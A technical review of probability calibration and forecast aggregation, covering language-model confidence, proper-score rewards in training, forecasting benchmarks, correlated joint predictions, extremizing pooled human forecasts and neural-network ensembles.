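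Kalai and colleagues argue that the way language models are tested often rewards guessing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong. On such a test, "I don't know" scores zero and a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model that always guesses. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance would lose 0.2 on average and should abstain.

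This scheme is one of the elementary scores from which every proper rule is built, so it discourages wild guesses without rewarding an exact probability. However, the argument about grading concerns incentives and does not measure how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from such tests.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Next-token calibration does not obviously imply that a model's confidence in a whole answer is right, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and using the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it makes up 70% of the sample.

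They ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a few words or a full sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were less accurate.

Their explanation extends the argument about adjustments. Suppose a model's most common answer makes up 70% of its samples on certain questions but is right on only 60% of those questions. The model could lower its cross-entropy by making every phrasing of that answer a little less likely on those questions. This change has to start with the first word, so the model must be able to tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly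 when no such improvement is available. They conjecture that pretraining finds all of these improvements, and they have partial proofs and some experimental support. In one experiment, they trained small add-ons to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question. The models for which this was easy were also better calibrated.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests why. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with cross-entropy, and both were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimization, was much worse calibrated. That method trains a model to favour the answers people prefer and does not use a proper loss. Because the three models share so much else, this is fairly good evidence that the change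 of objective matters, but it comes from only one family of models.

Letting a base model reason step by step made it underconfident on mathematics. The model cannot predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem, so the mechanism no longer applies. In a typical case, the right answer might make up 60% of the samples while the wrong ones are scattered over many values. If that happens on every problem, the most common answer is always right but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier set of mathematics problems and overconfident on the harder one. Any claim that language models are overconfident therefore has to specify the stage of training, how the model answers and how confidence is measured.

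### Rewarding the right answer and the right confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this with a reward that includes a proper score. They asked the model for an answer and a confidence q, and subtracted the Brier score of q from the point for a right answer:

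reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The log loss would not work in place of the Brier score here. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for reporting that confidence honestly would be p minus the entropy at p. At p = 50%, that is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, which is better than honestly reporting the best answer whenever that answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers would shrink this range but not eliminate it, because the entropy exceeds any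 fixed multiple of p when p is close enough to zero. The log loss is still strictly proper for the confidence, but the model also chooses which event to forecast when it chooses its answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, regardless of direction, across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

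| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The ordinary right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse only on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell because accuracy rose. The trained model had 63% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, as it would if it claimed almost 100% confidence every time, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The base model already stated far too much confidence, so the reward mostly left existing overconfidence in place.

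Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the model trained on the ordinary reward was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, the ECE on mathematics was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the Brier score added. On unfamiliar datasets, the models trained with the Brier score remained fairly overconfident. Their stated confidences in incompatible answers to the same question sometimes added up to more than 100%.

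Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested two later models that other groups had trained to forecast events, using rewards that included proper scores. OpenForecaster-8B's reward combined accuracy with the Brier score, and Future-as-a-label-32B's was based on the log loss. (The log loss is safe for yes/no questions, where the model cannot choose the event.) One test set had 1,614 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The other had 3,208 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. The table compares each model with the general-purpose model its developers started from.

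| Model | ECE, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.046 | 0.159 |

On the first set, training with proper scores roughly halved the error. On Kalshi, training helped one model a little and made the other clearly worse. A model can therefore learn well-calibrated forecasts for one source of questions and lose that calibration on another. Training rewards honest probabilities for the training questions, and a model can learn habits from them that are wrong elsewhere, such as assuming a particular base rate. The comparison does not show that the Brier score is the better reward, because the two models also differ in size and training questions.

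### Forecasts of events after training

Questions that resolve after a model's training are a good test of calibration, because the model cannot have memorized the answers. Dai and colleagues found that forecasts stated in words were overconfident on such questions too. On the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, the ECE was 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.119 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.055 for the average human forecast on those sites.

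Token probabilities were less well calibrated. When Dai and colleagues had three open models reason about a question and then answer yes or no, the probabilities of those two words had an ECE between 0.22 and 0.27. The reasoning has usually reached an answer before the model writes it, so the token probability mostly reflects how likely the model is to repeat that answer. Damani and colleagues found the same problem on HotpotQA, where answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.36.

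*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used a test called KalshiBench to measure the calibration of five leading models of the time. Each model was given 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025, 40% of them to "yes". It answered yes or no, then stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". Nel reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.284 and 0.395 for the others, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

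Most of these figures are probably too high, because four of the models seem to have misread the instructions. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave "yes" a probability below 50% on only one of them. On the other 230 it was presumably stating its confidence in "no", which the test then counted as confidence in "yes". The table compares these counts for all five models. Its last column subtracts accuracy from the average confidence in whichever answer had a probability above 50%. This difference does not depend on how a model read the instructions.

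| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported ECE | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |

All five models were still overconfident on average. With 300 questions, the accuracy figures have a standard error of almost 3 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy could be due to chance for Claude Opus 4.5, but probably not for the other four. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. The models come from five developers and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning is responsible. Nel also suggests that ordinary language-model training does not penalize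 miscalibrated confidence. This is wrong for token probabilities, because cross-entropy penalizes their miscalibration, but it is a fair description of confidence stated in words.

Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instructions, so we can calculate a calibration slope from its results. Regressing the outcomes on its forecasts, using Nel's averages for each tenth of the scale, gives a slope of about 0.6 on the probability scale, with a standard error of 0.1. That is worse than the gap of 4.5 points suggests, because the exaggeration is concentrated at the extremes. Events it forecast at about 95% happened 70% of the time, and events it forecast at about 5% happened 19% of the time.

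By the formula for averages of equally overconfident forecasts, averaging forecasts with a slope of 0.6 can't produce a calibrated forecast, however many are averaged, if the correlation between them is above 0.6. Models released since 2025 may have a better slope, but anyone who wants to pool them needs to measure that slope on questions like those the pool will be used for.

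## Totals and joint predictions built from many forecasts

The two attempts at a programming task showed that separate forecasts leave out how the outcomes are correlated. Scoring each forecast separately gives a forecaster no reason to supply that information, and leaving it out can cause a large error when someone adds up many forecasts.

### A hundred forecasts of 10%

Suppose a bank has made 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and wants to predict how many borrowers will default. The expected number of defaults is 10, however the defaults are related, because expected values add up. The spread does depend on the relationship. If n events all have probability p and every two have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

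np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 loans each have a 10% chance of default and the defaults are independent, the total number of defaults has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. If each pair of defaults has a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 98.1 and the standard deviation is 9.9. A bank that wrongly assumes independence in the second case therefore predicts less than a third of the true standard deviation. Its forecast of the total is overconfident, even though its 10% forecasts for individual loans are calibrated.

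The possibility of a recession could cause a correlation of this size. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a recession, and each loan has about a 38% chance of default in a recession and about a 7% chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10%. If the bank assumes independence, it puts the chance of 20 or more defaults at 0.2%. The right answer is 10%, because a recession almost always causes that many defaults and an ordinary year almost never does.

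Larger portfolios make the overconfidence worse. At a correlation of 0.1, assuming independence understates the standard deviation by a factor of 3.3 for 100 loans and 10 for 1,000. Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the standard deviation for 100 loans from 3 to 4.2.

Uncertainty about the probability itself has the same effect. A forecaster who thinks 70% and 90% are equally likely can report 80% for a single event. But if 100 events share that unknown probability, the number that occur has a standard deviation of 10.7, while treating the probability as known to be 80% gives only 4. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, point out more generally that outcomes can be independent given the true probabilities and still be dependent for anyone who doesn't know them.

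Assuming independence can also make a forecast too cautious. Suppose 100 runners compete for ten places in a final, and each has a 10% chance of qualifying. If their results were independent, the number of qualifiers would have a standard deviation of 3. The actual standard deviation is zero because exactly ten will qualify, so each runner's success slightly lowers everyone else's chances.

Positive correlation reduces the spread of a difference, although it increases the spread of a total. Suppose the forecasts of air pressure at two nearby weather stations each have a standard deviation of 2 units, and the pressures have a correlation of 0.99. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.28, but assuming independence gives 2.8. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) describes several weather models that give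 only single values or a separate distribution for each variable and location. Neither is enough to calculate the spread of such a difference.

### Two events at once

Suppose two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. Multiplying gives a 1% chance that both fail, which is right only if the failures are uncorrelated.

| Correlation between failures | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
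| −0.11 | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The 1% estimate is too low if a power cut can disable both safeguards, since their failures are then positively correlated. It is too high if one fails only in hot weather and the other only in cold weather, since they never fail together. The direction of the error also depends on the question, because positive correlation makes it more likely that both safeguards fail but less likely that at least one does.

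*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) studies when a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For example, the chance of warm weather plus the chance of rain, minus the chance of both, cannot exceed 100%. Such conditions limit the joint probability but don't determine it. For the two safeguards, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

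The same problem affects prediction intervals. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) notes that two independent 90% intervals both contain their true values only 81% of the time, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. With ten intervals, this falls to 35%. A reader who expects all ten to contain their true values 90% of the time is overconfident because they have misread the intervals, not because the model is miscalibrated.

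One remedy is to ask for the joint probability directly, as the benchmark ForecastBench does with its combination questions, but the answers may be inconsistent with each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked that someone could make by betting against those probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are coherent. One model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.3% to two adjacent ranges of returns, but 81.7% to the combined range. Betting on the two parts and against the whole guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar.

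For GPT-OSS-120B, the model Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, the average guaranteed profit was 0.2 cents per dollar for questions about one stock. Adding questions about the joint returns of two stocks raised the profit by another 0.24 cents. More questions can never lower this measure, so they also compared sets with equal numbers of questions, and again found less coherence where the events were more closely related. Incoherence means that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though coherent forecasts can also be badly wrong.

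### Scoring outcomes together

If a forecaster states a probability for every combination of outcomes, we can apply a proper score to the combination that occurs. Wen and colleagues define a joint cross-entropy that treats each combination as one outcome. Like ordinary cross-entropy, it is strictly proper, so it rewards forecasters for correctly predicting how the outcomes depend on each other.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between single and joint forecasts with two coins. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to have heads on both sides or tails on both sides. For either coin, the right forecast for any single toss is a 50% chance of heads. For two tosses of the second coin, the right forecast is 50% for two heads and 50% for two tails. A forecaster who treats the tosses as independent gives each of the four combinations 25%.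 If each toss is scored separately, this forecaster and one who understands the coin both have a total log loss of 1.39 nats. Scoring the pair jointly leaves the first forecaster's loss at 1.39 nats but lowers the second's to 0.69.

For the bank's 100 loans, assuming independence gives an average joint log loss of 32.5 nats, compared with 29.4 for the true joint distribution. Most of the difference comes from recessions, when the independent forecast's loss is 26 nats higher. In an ordinary year it is only half a nat higher, so a few ordinary years would provide little evidence of the problem.

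Better joint predictions can lead to better decisions. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two of four films to a customer and wants at least one to appeal. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of appealing to a random customer, and the other two each have a 50% chance. Recommending the two 62% films succeeds 87% of the time. Recommending the two 50% films succeeds nearly every time, because half of customers almost certainly like one of them and the other half almost certainly like the other.

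Wen and colleagues also prove that, for any decision with rewards between 0 and 1, if a forecaster's joint log loss exceeds the minimum by d nats, the best action according to the forecast earns on average at most √(2d) less than the best possible action. This bound is loose, since an excess of 0.02 nats still allows a reward shortfall of 0.2. Scoring predictions separately gives no similar guarantee. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that a model can have a small loss on individual predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

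### What the experiments found

The Neural Testbed generates yes/no classification problems from small neural networks, so the researchers know the true probabilities. They trained several kinds of model on up to 1,000 examples and measured how far each model's log loss exceeded that of the true probabilities, both for single predictions and for ten predictions together.

| Method | Excess loss, one prediction | Excess loss, ten together |
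|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling networks by a Markov chain method | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods are almost equal on single predictions but differ by up to 30% on ten predicted jointly. A single network can only multiply its probabilities, so its joint loss is roughly ten times its single loss. The other methods use many networks that represent different possible explanations of the data, so they can multiply the probabilities within each network and then average the products. For the coin with two identical sides, one network would assign 100% to heads and another 100% to tails. Averaging their probabilities and then multiplying gives 25% for two heads, while multiplying first gives the correct 50%.

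An ordinary ensemble gained almost nothing from this, presumably because its members were too similar. Adding a different fixed random function to each network (the "prior functions" in the table) helped, especially when data were scarce. In a separate test, models had to learn by trial and error which of 1,000 actions gave the highest reward. Their performance correlated strongly with the joint loss, but not significantly with the loss on single predictions.

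*Epistemic Neural Networks* describes a method that takes less computation, which adds a small network with a random input to an existing model. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the addition hardly changed the quality of single predictions. But the combined model made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks.

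*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) found the same gap in data on people's economic behaviour. It compares joint forecasts of several quantities with forecasts that treat their errors as independent. Both versions give each quantity the same distribution, so their scores are identical when each quantity is scored separately. The joint version had a loss of 0.061 and the independent version 0.090 on the variogram score, a proper score that depends on differences between pairs of quantities.

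A model can sometimes learn how outcomes depend on each other without being trained on a joint score. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a weather model, FGN, with a proper score applied separately at each location. FGN's forecasts of regional averages scored 8.7% better on average than those of GenCast, an earlier model trained on the joint distribution. Its forecasts of wind speed, which depends on two separately scored variables, scored 4.8% better.

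Alet and colleagues say the score does not guarantee that a model learns correlations between locations, because a separate model for each location could have an excellent score everywhere and still miss every correlation. They think FGN learned them because of its design. The same 32 random numbers determine the variation in all 87 million values of a forecast, so the easiest way to predict each location well is probably to learn how locations vary together. A simplified version of FGN also beat GenCast on almost every measure.

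Models that predict one value at a time can also produce a joint distribution. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) describes drawing one value from the model's forecast, adding it to the data as if it had been observed, and then predicting the next. The resulting joint distribution may depend on the order of the predictions. The paper derives measures of this inconsistency that don't require knowing the true distribution, and proves that they give a lower bound on how far the model's predictions are from it.

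### Small errors in long texts

A language model also predicts one token at a time, but its training loss scores the joint distribution, because the token losses add up to the log loss of the whole text. If the model's predictions were perfect, dependence between tokens within a text would cause no problem. Small errors can still have large effects when the model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next.

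Suppose a model is perfect except that at every step it gives a total probability of 0.1% to tokens that never occur there in human text. This raises its cross-entropy by only 0.001 nats per token. But if it writes 1,000 tokens, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will be such an error. From then on, the model is continuing a text unlike those it learned from, and its low training loss is weak evidence that its predictions there are accurate.

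Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in the models of the time in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They compared the models' log loss on human text with the entropy of the text the models generated, which is the log loss they would average on human text if their probabilities were right. Both were expressed as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text but rose to 61.2 in its own long texts. Perplexity also rose for three other models, with the smallest increase from 28.1 to 34.7.

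These models were underconfident about whole texts by Neyman's definition, which compares expected and actual scores, because their expected loss was higher than their actual loss on human writing. So accumulated error does not necessarily cause overconfidence. Braverman and colleagues proved that raising the probability of every whole text to a suitable power, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, would correct the entropy without increasing the cross-entropy. But the rescaling is impractical because it requires summing over all possible texts.

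The problem persists in larger models. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and computer code. Entropy still rose as the models wrote, and on ordinary text it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. At the rate of improvement they estimate for text, reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. Improvement was faster for code. Their explanation is that ordinary text contains so many rare words and ideas that even a huge training set includes many that appear only once, and when a model writes one of these, the text that follows is more likely to go wrong.

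Developers usually control the problem by making unlikely tokens even less likely when the model generates text. Cao and colleagues found that this lowers the entropy but raises the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, had the same effect. It left the largest models with too little entropy and overconfident about whole texts, although their base versions had been underconfident. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that post-trained models' sampled answers often agree with each other more than their accuracy justifies.

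## Tests with human forecasters and neural-network ensembles

Plain averages of people's forecasts have usually been too cautious when checked against outcomes, as the theorem about calibrated forecasters predicts. Correcting them is harder because some pools of similar forecasters need almost no extremizing, and several correction methods produced overconfident forecasts on new questions.

### The geopolitical tournament

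Most of the evidence about human forecasters comes from a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, posed 100 to 150 questions a year about world events, and five university groups competed to answer them most accurately. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of forecasters.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Forecasters could update their probabilities until a question closed. They received a flat payment for taking part and knew the project would grade them by the Brier score, so most had little reason to misreport, though leaderboards may have tempted a few to exaggerate.

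Baron and colleagues looked for the extremizing factor that gave the lowest Brier score on 80 first-year questions with two possible outcomes. For each question, they split the forecasters into two halves by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasters | Pool | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 21% |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 9% |
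| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 29% |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 17% |

These are large corrections. A factor of 2.43 turns a mean forecast of 70% into 89%, and a factor of 3.08 turns it into 93%. Extremizing improved the mean forecasts of both halves, but it helped the less expert half more, so that its mean forecast went from worse than that of the self-rated experts to better.

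Baron and colleagues' model predicts the lower factors for experts. The results also suggest that experts' forecasts contain less random error. Baron and colleagues used the gap between the factors for the mean and the median to estimate that this error had a standard deviation of 2.5 in log-odds for the experts and 3.0 for the others.

The factors are less precise than they appear from the published error margins of 0.03 to 0.09. Those margins are standard deviations of the estimates obtained by leaving out one question at a time, which barely differ because they share nearly all their data. The usual conversion to a standard error multiplies the margins by about nine, giving 2.4 ± 0.5 for the experts' mean and 3.1 ± 0.8 for the others'. The two halves answered the same questions, so some of the error cancels in the comparison, but the difference could still be due to chance. The evidence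 that the medians needed some extremizing is stronger, since both factors are more than two standard errors above 1. Baron and colleagues also calculated the improved scores on the questions they had used to choose the factors, which slightly overstates the gains.

A more basic problem is that the formula moves forecasts away from 50%, while events in these tournaments may be much rarer than that. In a set of 123 second-year questions, 23 of the events (19%) happened. Suppose forecasters know nothing about individual questions and say 35% every time. The best factor is then about 2.3, because it lowers 35% to 19%, even though these forecasters have no separate evidence to combine and have only overestimated how often the events happen. A fitted factor above 1 can therefore reflect miscalibrated members as well as unshared evidence, and Baron and colleagues' results don't separate the two.

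### Corrections that went too far

A correction is more convincing if it works on questions that weren't used to choose it. In *Probability aggregation in time-series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) used 166 questions from the project, with forecasts from 2,365 people. They fitted each method to nine tenths of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every question had been in the test set. Each method produced a new combined forecast every day a question was open. The table gives each question equal weight.

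| Method | Brier score on new questions | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed average of probabilities | 0.102 | Underconfident |
| Model of changing log-odds, no correction | 0.089 | Underconfident |
| Smoothed average, with a fitted curve to extremize it | 0.091 | Overconfident |
| Logarithmic pool with fitted multipliers | 0.090 | Overconfident |
| Model of changing log-odds, fully Bayesian correction | 0.083 | Overconfident |
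| Model of changing log-odds, correction fitted separately | 0.082 | Well calibrated |

The two methods without a correction were too cautious, and three of the four with a correction were overconfident. Overfitting is a likely reason for the overconfidence. The logarithmic pool, for example, had to learn a separate multiplier for each of five levels of self-rated expertise from only about 150 questions. Because every method started from the same forecasts, the results are direct evidence that the combining step can create overconfidence.

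All three overconfident methods still had better scores than the underconfident average. On questions that closed within 30 days, the Bayesian method had the best score, 0.052. Satopää and colleagues explain that these questions were mostly easy, so exaggerated forecasts usually leaned toward the correct outcome. On questions open for one to two months, the Bayesian method scored 0.110, compared with 0.106 for the same model without a correction.

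The researchers reworded questions where necessary so that exactly half of the events happened. This makes the base rate 50%, but it doesn't remove the problem with rare events. A 35% forecast that something will change becomes a 65% forecast that it won't, and extremizing improves both.

Satopää and colleagues also describe their forecasters as underconfident at the group level. Their model compares each person's forecast with the best estimate based on everyone's information, so a calibrated forecaster who has only some of that information would also count as underconfident. The finding is more a measure of how much evidence the forecasters don't share than of their individual calibration.

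A simpler correction with a single parameter is less likely to overfit. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested one on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people and found that it outperformed several widely used methods. The amount of extremizing is still hard to determine from so few events. The factors usually quoted from this work range from 1.16 to 3.92, which would change a pooled forecast of 70% to 73% and 97% respectively.

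All these methods apply the same correction to every question. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) also uses the shape of the distribution of forecasts. If most people give similar probabilities and a few lie far to one side, the few may know something that the majority doesn't. The paper reports that this adjustment improved predictions on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions. That fits the theory, since two groups with the same average forecast can hold different evidence.

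### Why teams may need less extremizing

Mellers and colleagues assigned most forecasters at random to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. Before the second year, they placed the 60 best performers in five teams of "superforecasters". The scores below are for individual forecasts made in the middle two weeks of second-year questions. They include the errors for both "yes" and "no", so always saying 50% on a yes/no question scores 0.5 rather than 0.25.

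| Forecasters | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.19 (training not separated) | |

Teamwork and training improved both calibration and the ability to distinguish between events. Random assignment makes this good evidence about the effect of teams, but not about superforecasters, whom the project selected for their track record. These results concern the members' calibration, and Mellers and colleagues did not compare pooling rules in these experiments.

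Team members also exchanged news articles and reasons, and those who wrote more comments tended to forecast better. Because of this sharing, each member's forecast already includes much of what the others know, so there is less for extremizing to correct.

Discussion may also reduce random error. The blog Entropic Thoughts summarizes a 2021 analysis by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers that divides forecasting errors into bias, lack of information, and noise. The Brier score was 0.19 for people with training and 0.14 for people in teams, and reduced noise accounts for 0.03 of the difference. Random error pulls an average of probabilities towards 50%, so the reduction in noise should also make a team's mean forecast need less extremizing.

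In their study of information diversity, Satopää and colleagues say that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. Their Gaussian model shows why. If 24 forecasters each see 10% of the relevant information, any two share 70% of what they know, and all forecast a 70% probability, the model's combined forecast is 77%. If each sees half of the information and any two share 98% of what they know, the combined forecast is only 70.5%.

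The model still helped somewhat on forecasts by 44 superforecasters for the 123 second-year questions. It uses the forecasts themselves, not past outcomes, to estimate how much evidence the forecasters share. Forecasts far from 50% suggest that the forecasters are well informed, and similar forecasts suggest that their information is shared.

| Combined forecast | Brier score | Penalty for miscalibration |
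|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 0.152 | 0 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.128 | 0.025 |
| Pool based on the model | 0.123 | 0.020 |

The model always extremizes unless all the forecasts are identical, so its improvement over the average is modest support for extremizing even among superforecasters. The improvement is 7%, compared with 21% to 29% for the mean forecasts in Baron and colleagues' data. Nearly half of the 7% came from switching to the logarithmic pool, before the model added any extremizing. The model also assumes a prior of 50%, so part of the remaining gain may come from moving forecasts of rare events towards zero.

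### The record on Metaculus

On Metaculus, extremizing worked for some kinds of question but not others. For yes/no questions, extremizing the logarithmic pool by a factor derived from theory gave good scores, although the theory's assumptions clearly don't hold exactly on a public website.

The results were worse for continuous questions about AI, which ask for a distribution over dates or quantities. Extremizing such a forecast narrows the distribution. Metaculus compared the community's ordinary combined forecast with one that weighted forecasters by their track record and extremized the result. On the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, the ordinary forecast scored 0.096 and the extremized one 0.103. The difference was larger on Metaculus's log score, where higher is better, with 0.969 for the ordinary forecast and 0.842 for the extremized one.

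On the questions with the worst scores, the community was already overconfident, and extremizing added to the error. The log score can penalize a narrow forecast in the wrong place almost without limit, while the other score, as Metaculus calculates it, has a maximum loss. These questions are therefore mainly evidence about the members' calibration. If forecasters are overconfident about a subject, extremizing can make the pooled forecast worse, even if it worked on other subjects. The two combined forecasts also weight people differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extremizing.

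### Pools of statistical models

In their own test, Lichtendahl and colleagues pooled predictions from a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost instead of from people. The last two are methods that combine many decision trees. The models predicted defaults among about 1.06 million American home loans acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted, and defects among about 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The table gives the log loss on cases not used to fit the models.

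| Forecast | Loans | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (XGBoost) | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Plain average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Weighted average | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Weighted average, extremized with a fitted curve | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' pool | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Extremizing the weighted average by pushing forecasts towards the nearer of 0 and 1 made it worse on both tasks. Lichtendahl and colleagues' pool, which starts from the base rate instead, had the lowest loss. It beat an existing method that combines log-odds by at most 0.0003 nats, and they chose one of the pool's parameters using the same held-out cases. They present the results as evidence that their method is plausible, not that it is superior.

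Their pool extremized the plain average in about 80% of cases and anti-extremized it in the other 20%. Unequal weights can cause anti-extremizing even when the average hasn't counted shared evidence twice. In the loan data, XGBoost had a weight of 0.61, logistic regression 0.37 and the random forest 0.08. If XGBoost predicts 12% and the other two predict 20%, the average is 17% and the fitted pool gives about 16%. That is closer to the base rate because the best model predicts a lower risk than the others.

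Cases where all three models agree tell us more about shared evidence, because the weights then don't affect the average. The loan weights sum to 1.06, so when all three models predict 30%, the fitted pool gives about 31%. By comparison, the factor that Baron and colleagues fitted to experts' mean forecasts turns 30% into 11%, although part of that change corrects for the base rate. The three models learned from the same records, so it makes sense that their agreement adds little.

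### Ensembles of neural networks

The members of a neural-network ensemble usually have even more in common. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) sets out the standard method, which is to train several copies of a network on the same data with a proper scoring rule, starting each from different random weights, and then average their probabilities. In the paper's image-classification tests, adding networks lowered the log loss, and the ensembles were less confident than single networks about kinds of image that were not in the training data.

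Many image classifiers of that period were overconfident, so averaging their predictions usually improved calibration by lowering confidence. This benefit depends on the members being overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery's *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2021) studied networks trained on small datasets, some with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Mixup already makes each network less confident. Averaging such networks still improved accuracy, but it could worsen calibration by making the ensemble underconfident.

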